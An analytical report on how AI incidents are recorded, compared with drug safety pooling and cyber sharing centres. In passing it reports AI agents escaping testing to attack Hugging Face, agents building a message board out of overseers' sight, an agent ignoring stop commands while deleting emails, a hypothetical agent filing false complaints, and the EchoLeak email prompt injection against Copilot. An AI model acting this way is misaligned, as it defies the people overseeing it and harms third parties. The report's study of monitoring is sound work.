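News coverage also adds errors. Wheatley writes that Hugging Face told OpenAI about the breach several weeks after it happened, but the two companies' notices came five days apart, which rules this out. TNW says that no monitoring caught the wiki activity, but Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, groups models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in a way that suggests all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. An analyst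 who relied on the summary would count three attackers instead of one.

In hindsight, the alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning of what followed two weeks later. To judge whether the on-call staff made a poor decision, one would need to know how many similar alerts they had received that spring and how many had turned out to be harmless. If there had been only two, they should probably have stopped the test, but if there had been 2,000, almost any rule strict enough to stop this test would also have stopped many harmless ones. OpenAI has not published the number of similar alerts, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked.

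## What public incident databases show and miss

Four public databases collect accounts of AI failures from many countries without having to wait for regulators to share their files. They are useful for tracking harms that people already recognise, such as deepfake fraud, but much less useful for detecting new kinds of failure. They rely mostly on press reports, while the early evidence of a new failure is usually in a developer's logs or in complaints that nobody has linked to AI.

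### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in articles. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions it had received by mid-2026. Most contributors find stories while reading the news, though some also use search alerts. Human editors then decide whether each story describes an incident.

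*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Atherton's winter and spring roundups had listed 108 and 109. The increase partly reflects Atherton's research. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern that small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

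The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes groups of news articles about the same event from a commercial news service, and language models label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. By 10 November 2026 it held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in mid-year.

Automation makes the monitor large but not very selective. The hazards it lists for 10 November include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres. The incidents it lists for that day include Australia's decision to create an AI regulator. An OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June prompted that decision, so anyone counting incidents by month would date the breach five months late.

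The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also collects public reports, and it includes disputes as well as harmful events. It held more than 850 cases by 2022. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that the AIAAIC repository and the AIID differ significantly in structure and in how much detail they record.

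The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). It uses language models to label each one by cause, type of risk, risk level under the EU AI Act and severity across 13 categories of harm. Finding a trend in both the AIID and the tracker therefore doesn't independently confirm it.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how far the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor overlap. The pragmatic framework says only that the AIID and the OECD monitor "likely" draw on many of the same sources. It also reports searches of both for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the OECD monitor, the larger database, returned 77 matches and the AIID 12. Removing duplicates and general stories left three individual cases from the OECD monitor and six from the AIID. The comparison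 is rough because the two searches used different filters. The framework doesn't report how many cases appeared in both databases, which is needed to estimate by capture-recapture how many both missed.

### When incidents double and use triples

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that, by the AIID's count, reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. According to the OECD monitor's home page, incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Both can be true, and neither shows whether AI systems have become more dangerous to use.

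Suppose reports of an AI agent's false complaints double from 40 to 80 a year while its use triples from two million tasks to six million. Reports per million tasks then fall by a third, from 20 to about 13.

The reported rate can also mislead if people become more or less willing to report. Suppose they reported one in ten false complaints in the first year but only one in twenty in the second, as the novelty wore off. The true number of false complaints would then have risen from 400 to 1,600, and the true rate by a third, from 200 to 267 per million tasks.

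It is also hard to decide what counts as a use. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) explains that regulators can divide car crashes by miles driven, but nobody keeps a register of deepfakes or counts the hiring decisions that AI influences. In a hospital, the denominator could be patient visits, decisions that a clinician makes with AI advice, or every output the software produces. Suppose AI contributes to 10 injuries during 1,000 visits, which involve 5,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs. The injury rate is 1% of visits, 0.2% of decisions or 0.005% of outputs. Two regulators that chose different denominators could not compare their rates, even if they shared every report. Santoro adds that an overall rate can hide worse results for some groups of patients, so hospitals would need to break the figures down by race, sex and insurance status.

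The pragmatic framework tries to work around missing data by estimating harm and use separately. In the self-harm study, the researchers estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week and applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations showing suicidal planning or intent. That gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated from OpenAI's data that the chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while use tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half.

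This fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying use by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so a mistake in the number of users would largely cancel out of harm per use, but a mistake in the rate would not. If OpenAI's figures are too favourable, or if other companies' chatbots improved less, the fall was smaller or didn't happen. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put a 59% probability on use growing while harm per use fell and 10% on both growing. In the remaining cases, the estimates were too close to tell. Their method produced no estimate for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported.

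### Checking press reports against compulsory ones

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare an incident database with better records. Companies that test them in California must report collisions within ten days and the cars' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used these records to check how well the AI Incident Database (AIID) reflects what happens on the road.

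Health agencies declare that a disease is spreading or under control even when case counts are poor, and the researchers wanted to do the same for AI incidents. They defined six phases for a type of incident: no evidence that it has occurred, rare occurrence, rapid growth, constant occurrence without effective controls, constant occurrence with effective controls, and rare occurrence because the controls work. An incident type starts in the first phase, may pass through others, and ideally ends in the last.

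Researchers compared monthly counts of the AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents with compulsory collision reports to the state from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20. The researchers also used each source separately to assign a phase to every month, and the results agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

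Differences in scope may explain part of this. The AIID series seems to have included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under a driver's supervision, which the state's records mostly don't cover. But even if the scopes matched, a collection of news stories would probably miss most minor collisions. An analyst with only the AIID would have had almost no idea in which months Californian collisions were increasing.

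The AIID was more useful when the researchers read its reports instead of counting them. Using their knowledge of the industry, they picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They conclude that an expert panel could judge the phase of a risk from such reports. This is plausible, but they did not test what a panel could have worked out at the time, because they already knew how events had turned out and had analysed the state's figures.

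They also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which no compulsory record exists. To estimate how much people used deepfake tools, they measured the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. A year's notice would be valuable, but they found the rise in hindsight. Popularity on GitHub also indicates how available the tools are rather than how many fakes people make.

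### Why merging the databases would not fix them

Before an event can enter a public database, someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to somebody who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. The pragmatic framework treats these as six filters whose biases multiply. If half of all events get through each filter, about 1.6% reach the database. In a country whose language few contributors read, perhaps only 40% get through each filter and 0.4% reach the database, which would make that country look almost four times as safe even if events were equally common there.

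Public incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country unfairly penalises residents of certain postcodes for years, it may never appear in any database. Combining databases that all depend on the news would leave this bias in place. Atherton's search of the local press did reduce it for one country, Kosovo.

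The entries also differ too much in size to be added up meaningfully. Atherton's list gives one incident number to Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two to a pair of delivery robots that reportedly hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Each choice is reasonable, since the robots belonged to different companies, but a simple count gives the robots twice the weight of the bans. In the self-harm study, the number of harmful conversations described in the AIID's matching entries rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns.

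Sometimes there is no single right way to count incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scandal in the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's role began. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some of the families' children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for every family. The OECD monitor can also split an incident by accident, because its software processes articles in four-day windows and may record a follow-up story published a week later as a new incident.

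Gaps in the AIID's classifications also limit comparison. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that its main scheme for types of harm covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and its main scheme for technical causes covered 188. A researcher studying which causes lead to which harms therefore had at most 188 incidents to work with. MIT now uses language models to label every incident, which solves the coverage problem. But labelling can't supply facts that the journalist didn't have. Paeth and colleagues note that even developers may be unable to provide these facts, for example if nobody kept the logs or a customer had modified the system.

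### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need to find the cause of an incident involving an AI agent. They need a timestamped log of the instructions the agent received, the pages or files it read, its written reasoning and its actions. They also need to know the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, and what had recently changed in them. Finally, they need a record of the tools the agent could use, such as a browser or a payment account, and of any errors these tools produced.

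In the imaginary case of the landlords' AI agent that falsely reports gas leaks and food poisoning, the log would show whether the agent invented the smell of gas because a repair form had failed, because the landlord's instructions were unclear, or because a webpage contained hidden commands. The version number would help show whether the complaints in Ohio and New York began with the same update. A newspaper story about a prank call to the fire department would include neither the log nor the version number.

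Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem using EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders can't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. These two faults would probably need different repairs, and a developer of a similar product would want to know which one to look for.

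Because logs often contain private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should include a redacted log, the exact version and basic facts about the tools, and that developers should keep the rest for investigators who ask. But developers don't keep everything for long. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policy. Some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

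Public databases can be slower than that. The AIID's mean delay for autonomous-vehicle incidents was 170 days, although its median delay for recent deepfakes was one day. In February 2026 an agent built with the software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The AIID did not assign the event an incident number until some time between May and July, at least two months later. An investigator who learned of it from the database might have found that the most useful evidence was gone.

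### Which warnings can come from public records

Public databases can help detect a danger made up of many small harms if someone assesses those harms together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether earlier incidents share the same root cause, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. Five cases warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action.

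Two of the five qualified only because the researchers grouped many small events. One was the mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, and the other was psychological harm to chatbot users. A single image or conversation would not have been severe enough. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have no working rule for grouping incidents, whereas EU rules for banks' computer failures require such grouping.

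Their test doesn't settle how well grouping would work in practice. The researchers applied their own criteria, and neither of the grouped harms reached the required severity in any single category on their numerical scale, so the outcome depended partly on judgement. They also chose ten notable cases. In a database with 1,600 entries, many involving the same few models, their rule might group unrelated events and raise many false alarms.

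Gomez and colleagues also found that for most types of incident, developers have nearly all the early evidence and the least incentive to report it. In an important exception, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI-generated news. According to Gomez and colleagues, even complete logs from every developer would not have revealed the pattern. Companies' records therefore can't replace public ones.

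The databases probably show the broad direction of change for harms that people carry out in public. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, and that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Changing news interest may exaggerate the trend but is unlikely to have created all of it.

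Public incident databases include almost no events from inside AI companies. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents had occurred before a system's release. When OpenAI's agents built their message board in May 2026, nobody could have found it by searching a public database, because only OpenAI's staff knew about it.

The AIID's founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would fill this gap by contributing their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. Companies fear lawsuits, and governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harm that could get powerful companies sued. McGregor therefore advises them to start with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. The initial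 scope would cover an agent that breaks into a server, but probably not one that sends a false complaint through an ordinary web form.

Rare failures spread over many users are the hardest to find, because each one has to pass all six filters separately. The case of the landlords' agent would be stopped at the second, since neither the fire department nor the journalist knew that AI was involved. Better statistics would not help much. The pragmatic framework requires analysts to begin with a precise question about a known harm, and it acknowledges that it will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. Somebody has to suspect the fault first. Anyone can then search years of public reports for earlier cases, much as the volunteers searched the web for the agents' odd usernames in September 2026.

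## How drug regulators pool reports across countries

Public AI incident databases can provide evidence for a risk that someone already suspects, but they seldom reveal a new one. Drug regulators have worked on the same problem since the 1960s. Countries send their reports of suspected side effects to one global database, where software examines each pairing of a medicine with a kind of harm, including pairings nobody had thought to check.

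This arrangement followed a disaster that doctors took years to recognise. From 1957, companies sold the sedative thalidomide in dozens of countries under several brand names, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children. A doctor who saw one affected baby had little reason to suspect a pill the mother had taken months earlier. Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately made the connection only in late 1961. In a letter to *The Lancet* that December, McBride asked whether other doctors had seen similar cases. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring, with ten member countries, as a permanent system for handling such questions.

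The thalidomide disaster is also an argument for separate authorities. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

### From one patient to the global database

Suppose a woman in Ghana has liver failure two weeks after starting a new antibiotic. Her doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the national pharmacovigilance centre. Patients and drug companies can report too. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, every member country has a national centre, set up by its health ministry or an equivalent authority, and must send data regularly. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* explains that the national centre reviews and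 analyses each report before passing it on.

The report then enters VigiBase, the WHO database that the Uppsala centre runs in Sweden. It held 44 million reports in January 2026, according to Barrett and colleagues. About 80% of its reports concern medicines and 20% vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. The centre welcomed Belize as the programme's 162nd member in August 2026 (Uppsala Monitoring Centre, 2026).

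Membership is nearly worldwide, but some regions supply far more reports than others. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that, excluding Covid-19 vaccines, 43.7% of VigiBase reports with a known location came from the Americas and 26.7% from Europe. The WHO's African region, which includes Ghana, supplied 1.6%.

Two shared vocabularies make the reports comparable. WHODrug, a dictionary of medicines, links each brand name to its active substance, so a German and an Australian report on thalidomide would now appear under the same heading. MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms, standardizes the terms for symptoms and diagnoses. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 different MedDRA terms in the four databases, and only 4% appeared in just one database. Coders can still disagree about which term fits a case, and Barrett and colleagues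 note that they do so more often with adverse events than with drugs.

The antibiotic's manufacturer may also report the same patient to another country's regulator, so the Uppsala centre has to look for duplicates. Its software gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than to one on paracetamol, because two unrelated patients are less likely to share a rare drug. The older version judged rarity by worldwide figures, which worked badly in countries where doctors prescribed different medicines. In one African country it would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports as suspected duplicates, almost 30%. A doctor who checked 15 of the flagged pairs found no true duplicates. The new version uses each country's own figures and would remove 286 reports. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the difference suggests that software tuned to a pool's largest contributors can easily discard evidence from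 small ones.

### How the screening works

VigiBase doesn't record how many people took the antibiotic, so nobody can use it to calculate the rate of liver failure among them. The Uppsala centre instead uses disproportionality analysis, which compares the reports on one drug with those on all other drugs.

Suppose that VigiBase holds 40 million reports and that 40,000 of them, or one in 1,000, mention acute liver failure. If 600 reports name the antibiotic and the drug has no particular connection with liver failure, about 0.6 of those 600 should mention it. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a piece of statistical software, gives the general formula for this expected count, E:

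E = (reports naming the drug × reports of the event) ÷ all reports

The software then compares E with O, the number of reports that mention both the drug and the event. The result is the information component, or IC:

IC = log2((O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and the adjusted ratio doubles with each additional point. Adding 0.5 to both counts reduces the influence of very small numbers. Without this adjustment, a single report against an expected 0.001 would look like a thousandfold excess. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, which uses a similar measure for drug interactions, explains that the adjustment is strong enough to prevent an alarm based on only one or two reports.

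Chance could still produce a high IC when there are few reports, so analysts look at the lower end of its 95% interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, uses this approximation:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

The amounts subtracted shrink as O grows. A lower limit above zero, with at least three reports, counts as a statistical signal.

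Suppose that 12 reports worldwide mention both the antibiotic and acute liver failure. The table compares the full database with the reports from one large country, which supplies 15% of all reports in it.

| | All countries | One country |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 40,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Reports of acute liver failure | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Reports naming the antibiotic | 600 | 90 |
| Expected reports of the pair (E) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
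| Observed reports of the pair (O) | 12 | 2 |
| IC | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Lower limit | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Statistical signal | Yes | No |

The country has about 22 times as many reports as expected, slightly more than the worldwide figure of 20 times, but two reports are too few to rule out chance. Two are always too few under this formula, because the lower limit would be about −0.3 even if E were zero. Three reports are enough for a signal if E is below about 0.33. (The R manual says the count must exceed three, but its own, more exact formula can also produce a signal from three.) A much smaller country might wait years for its third report.

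### From a statistical signal to a warning

The screening produces far more signals than anyone could review. Using a similar measure and excluding Covid-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 1.2 million pairs of drugs and reactions that had been reported together disproportionately often in VigiBase by the end of 2025. Most probably reflect known side effects, symptoms of the disease the drug treats, or chance.

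*Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection* (Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Uppsala centre narrowed down one such list. A program called vigiRank ranked the pairs by strength of evidence. To get the highest score, a pair needed reports from at least seven countries, four or more reports in the previous three years, and at least five with a written account of what happened. Teams of doctors, pharmacists and data scientists then checked whether the product label already warned of the problem, whether something else could explain the excess, and whether the reports contained enough detail to go further. Experienced assessors read the remaining cases one by one and searched the medical literature. The centre sent its conclusions to the national centres and published them in a WHO newsletter.

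The antibiotic would score well if its 12 reports came from many countries, but a fault confined to one country would score lower with the same number of reports. Sandberg and colleagues found that this scoring held back signals from North America and Oceania, which have few countries.

Experts are needed partly because an IC measures reporting, not risk. An IC of 3.5 doesn't mean the antibiotic makes liver failure 11 times as likely. Doctors may report a reaction more often after reading about it, or prescribe the drug to people who were already ill. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a false alarm about statins, the cholesterol drugs. People taking them appeared in a disproportionate number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. The US regulator investigated and found no increased risk, and later studies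 of whole groups of patients found none either.

Most reactions never enter the calculation because they are not reported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir put median under-reporting at 94%, and at 85% even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many signals begin with a clinician deciding that an event might be worth reporting, and that even a reaction the clinician recognises may never reach the national system.

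If all doctors reported half as often, O and E would both halve and their ratio would stay the same, but the smaller counts would make the result less certain. In the example, the large country misses the signal with two reports against an expected 0.09. If its doctors reported everything twice as often, it might have four reports against an expected 0.18. The lower limit would then be about 1.0, and the country would detect the signal from its own data. Reporting varies widely from place to place. Canada's national programme received reports of 4% of toxic epidermal necrolysis cases. Staff at a single Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

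### The whole database or its parts

Pooling reports can hide a reaction that affects only some patients. Across all of VigiBase, the antibiotic combination amoxicillin-clavulanic acid had no disproportionate link with aseptic meningitis, an inflammation around the brain that ordinary bacteria do not cause. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* reports that a link appeared when researchers analysed male patients separately.

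In 2016 PROTECT, a European public-private project, published a comparison of three methods for analysing reports in five databases. Two of the databases belonged to drug companies, one was national and two were international. A crude analysis treats all reports as one set. A stratified analysis calculates the expected count within each group, such as a country or an age band, and combines the results into a single adjusted figure. A subgroup analysis keeps the groups separate and raises a signal if the excess over the expected count is large enough in any of them.

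Subgroup analysis did better than stratified analysis in all five databases. It also outperformed the crude method in the large international databases, finding more of the known reactions and producing fewer false signals for each true one. In the smaller databases, it made the signals more reliable, but researchers tended to miss more reactions. Age and country or region were the most promising groupings.

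A later American study gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023), dividing patients by age raised the number of signals from 58 to 78, and dividing them by sex raised it to 67, but dividing reports by how serious the event was reduced it to 50. The study also measured how well each method distinguished true reactions from false ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Dividing by age scored highest, at 0.468, so none of the methods did better than guessing.

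Sandberg and colleagues searched 15.4 million VigiBase reports for excess reports of drug reactions in subgroups defined by age, sex, body weight, pregnancy, illness, country and region. Testing so many groups produces many coincidences, so they generally required a 99.9% interval above zero, not the usual 95%, and an excess at least twice as large as in the rest of the database. They assessed 354 of the resulting signals, examined 19 in depth and published seven. One concerned palpitations in Asian patients taking the diabetes drug glibenclamide. Six of the seven reactions were already established, so the new information was mostly about who was at greater risk.

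Combining reports from different countries may also weaken signals overall. Although VigiBase is larger, Panajotovikj and Mestres found disproportionate reporting in 16.1% of its drug-event pairs, compared with 21.1% in the main American drug database. They suggest that duplicate reports and differences in how countries report may dilute the associations. But the American database has its own mix of products and reporters, and a higher share of statistical signals doesn't necessarily mean a higher share of real dangers.

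All these researchers split up data that was already pooled and coded in one vocabulary. They could choose the groups and compare each with the rest, which an isolated national office can't do. PROTECT also tested the methods on established reactions, which doctors may report more readily than unknown ones. With those reservations, the results favour pooling reports, keeping the country and the patient's age on each, and analysing the groups separately. They don't support leaving a small country to analyse only its own reports.

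### Sending the question to the data

Even a single national regulator can split its reports across several databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost roughly $37 million a year. In March 2026 it launched a single platform to replace them, and its commissioner said the old systems had "created blind spots". The first version covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. MAUDE, the medical device report database, was due to follow by the end of May.

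Merging reports still doesn't show how many people use a product. The FDA uses a separate system for that, called Sentinel, which grew out of a 2007 law and a pilot that started in 2009. Insurers and health systems hold records of which patients received a drug and what happened to them afterwards. They convert these records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. A coordinating centre answers the FDA's questions by sending every partner the same program and combining the summary results, a method called federated analysis. This lets the FDA count how many people took a drug without a central store of medical records.

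After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Analysts used the pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug well known to cause bleeding. They found 1.6 stomach or intestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. The reports had probably looked alarming because doctors reported bleeding more readily with the new drug. But the comparison made little allowance for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a more careful FDA study of over 134,000 older patients found fewer strokes and brain bleeds with dabigatran than with warfarin, but about 28% more stomach and intestinal bleeding, the opposite of what the pilot had suggested.

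Sentinel's pilot also found a rare harm that a single insurer would probably have missed. Three insurers searched their records for intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in babies who had received the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq. The combined data covered about 508,000 first doses and suggested seven or eight extra cases, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 doses. If these cases were split equally, each insurer would have had two or three.

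Researchers at the University of Auckland coordinate the Global Vaccine Data Network, which applies the same idea across borders. For a study published in 2024, ten sites in eight countries, including Argentina, Denmark and New Zealand, followed one protocol to look for 13 conditions among 99 million people vaccinated against Covid-19. No participating country could have studied that many people alone. The sites sent the coordinators case counts and the numbers expected from earlier years, but no patient files. Several of the countries would have found it hard to send identifiable health records abroad.

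In federated analysis, unlike in a pool of reports, the partners can answer only the questions they are sent, and only in terms their records already contain. It is therefore better for checking a suspected risk than for finding a new one, although some programs can scan for many outcomes at once. The FDA, for example, learned of the bleeding from doctors' reports and then asked its partners about it.

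### The clots of 2021

AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine could cause rare blood clots, and discovering this was an urgent test of the international system. Within a month, several countries and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had identified and described the danger. The clots formed in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in people who also had low platelet counts.

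| Date in 2021 | Authority | What it found or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria | Suspended one batch after one recipient died and another fell seriously ill |
| 11 March | Denmark, Norway and Iceland | Paused the vaccine after reports of clots, one of them fatal |
| 11 March | EMA | Reported 30 clotting events of all kinds among about 5 million people vaccinated, no more than usual |
| 13 March | Norway | Reported three health workers under 50 in hospital with clots, bleeding and few platelets |
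| 15 March | Germany | Counted seven clots in the brain's veins among 1.6 million people vaccinated, with about one expected; paused the vaccine |
| 18 March | United Kingdom | Reported five such clots with low platelets among 11 million people vaccinated |
| 18 March | EMA | Counted 18 clots in the brain's veins among about 20 million people; 12 were in people under 50, with 1.35 expected |
| 7 April | EMA | Listed the clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect, after reviewing 62 cases in the brain's veins and 24 in the abdomen |

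The pooled count of 11 March was accurate but falsely reassuring. Clots in the legs and lungs are common, so 30 clots of all kinds among 5 million people were not unusual. Doctors and regulators saw the danger once they counted the rare type separately. If one case was expected in Germany, the chance of seeing seven or more was about 1 in 12,000.

Adding British cases to German ones would have made the danger look smaller. Germany had 4.4 cases per million people vaccinated and the United Kingdom fewer than 0.5, and the two together had about one per million. The case definitions differed slightly, but age probably explains much of the gap, because the reaction was more common in younger people. The United Kingdom had started with its oldest residents, while Germany had at first kept the vaccine for people under 65, and Norway had given it to many health workers. This comparison was possible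 only because the countries had different vaccination policies.

Norway might have detected the danger without other countries' data. Doctors in Oslo described five patients, all health workers aged 32 to 54, among about 130,000 people vaccinated. That was plainly too many cases for a group that size to be a coincidence, and specialists recognised the combination from a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin.

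International exchange made the warning more precise. The EMA could break down cases from some thirty countries by age, and it found no evidence that particular batches were to blame, as Austria had first suspected. A laboratory in Greifswald, Germany, examined 11 patients from Germany and Austria. On 9 April, it and the Oslo group both published reports of patients with antibodies that activate platelets. Doctors elsewhere then knew which test to order and which treatments to avoid.

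The authorities still reached different decisions on the same evidence. The EMA continued to judge that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, the United Kingdom offered people under 30 an alternative, and Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether on 14 April. Denmark had few infections and other vaccines to use, so even if stopping was right for Danes, it could be wrong for a country with neither advantage.

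The Global Vaccine Data Network's study confirmed the link almost three years later. It found 69 clots in the brain's veins after a first dose of the vaccine, when 21 were expected. That is 3.2 times the usual number, compared with about 20 times in the Danish and Norwegian study of 2021. The Network's study was larger and had a narrower margin of error, but it averaged results across places that had vaccinated people of very different ages. The Danish and Norwegian study would have been more useful for deciding whether to vaccinate a 30-year-old nurse.

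### What made pooling possible

Drug regulators could combine their reports because the products are stable and have agreed names. A capsule of dabigatran in Ohio contains the same substance as one in Oslo, and will contain it next year, whereas a developer may change an AI model between two reports. A batch number can identify a faulty consignment of a medicine. The WHO has assigned international names to drug substances since the 1950s, so reports about the same drug from 1990 and last week can be counted together.

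The law guarantees national centres a basic supply of reports to send to Uppsala, even when doctors are too busy to write them. Doctors in many countries report voluntarily, but companies in the EU and the United States must generally report serious suspected reactions within 15 days. In the United States, this rule covers only reactions that the drug's label doesn't already list. Because the duty covers suspected reactions, a company doesn't have to prove that its drug caused the harm before reporting it.

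The shared vocabulary took much longer to build than the rules. The WHO programme began in 1968, but MedDRA came into use only at the end of the 1990s. According to Panajotovikj and Mestres, about 70% of all VigiBase reports have arrived since 2016. Many of them still lack detail. On VigiBase's completeness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the median score is 0.35 for reports since 2015, compared with 0.32 for earlier ones. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a resolution on improving pharmacovigilance. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, the resolution stresses the timely detection of safety signals, which was the programme's original purpose.

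## How cyber security sharing centres work, and what audits of them found

American companies have mostly shared cyber security warnings voluntarily, often with competitors, whereas drug companies must report suspected reactions. AI developers are in a similar position to the companies sharing cyber warnings, since they hold most of the early evidence of new failures and seldom have to disclose it. More than 25 years of cyber sharing have produced some useful warnings, but federal audits show that participation can collapse even while every legal protection is in force.

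### From a presidential directive to the banks

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting banking, power, telecommunications and other essential services from attack. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive required officials to encourage the owners to create a single information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. It suggested modelling the centre partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Industry instead built a separate centre for each sector, and there are now more than twenty.

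The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999. It is a non-profit funded by membership fees from thousands of banks, insurers and other firms in dozens of countries.

Suppose a bank in Ohio finds that an emailed invoice has installed spying software on a cashier's computer. Its security team picks out the "indicators", traces that another firm could use to recognise the same attack. These might be the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the attached file and the internet address where the software sends stolen data. The bank submits them to FS-ISAC through a secure website, anonymously or under its own name. Analysts check the submission, remove anything identifying the bank or its customers, compare it with other reports and send out an alert. Many members' systems load the indicators automatically, so a bank in Oslo might block the addresses before the invoice arrives.

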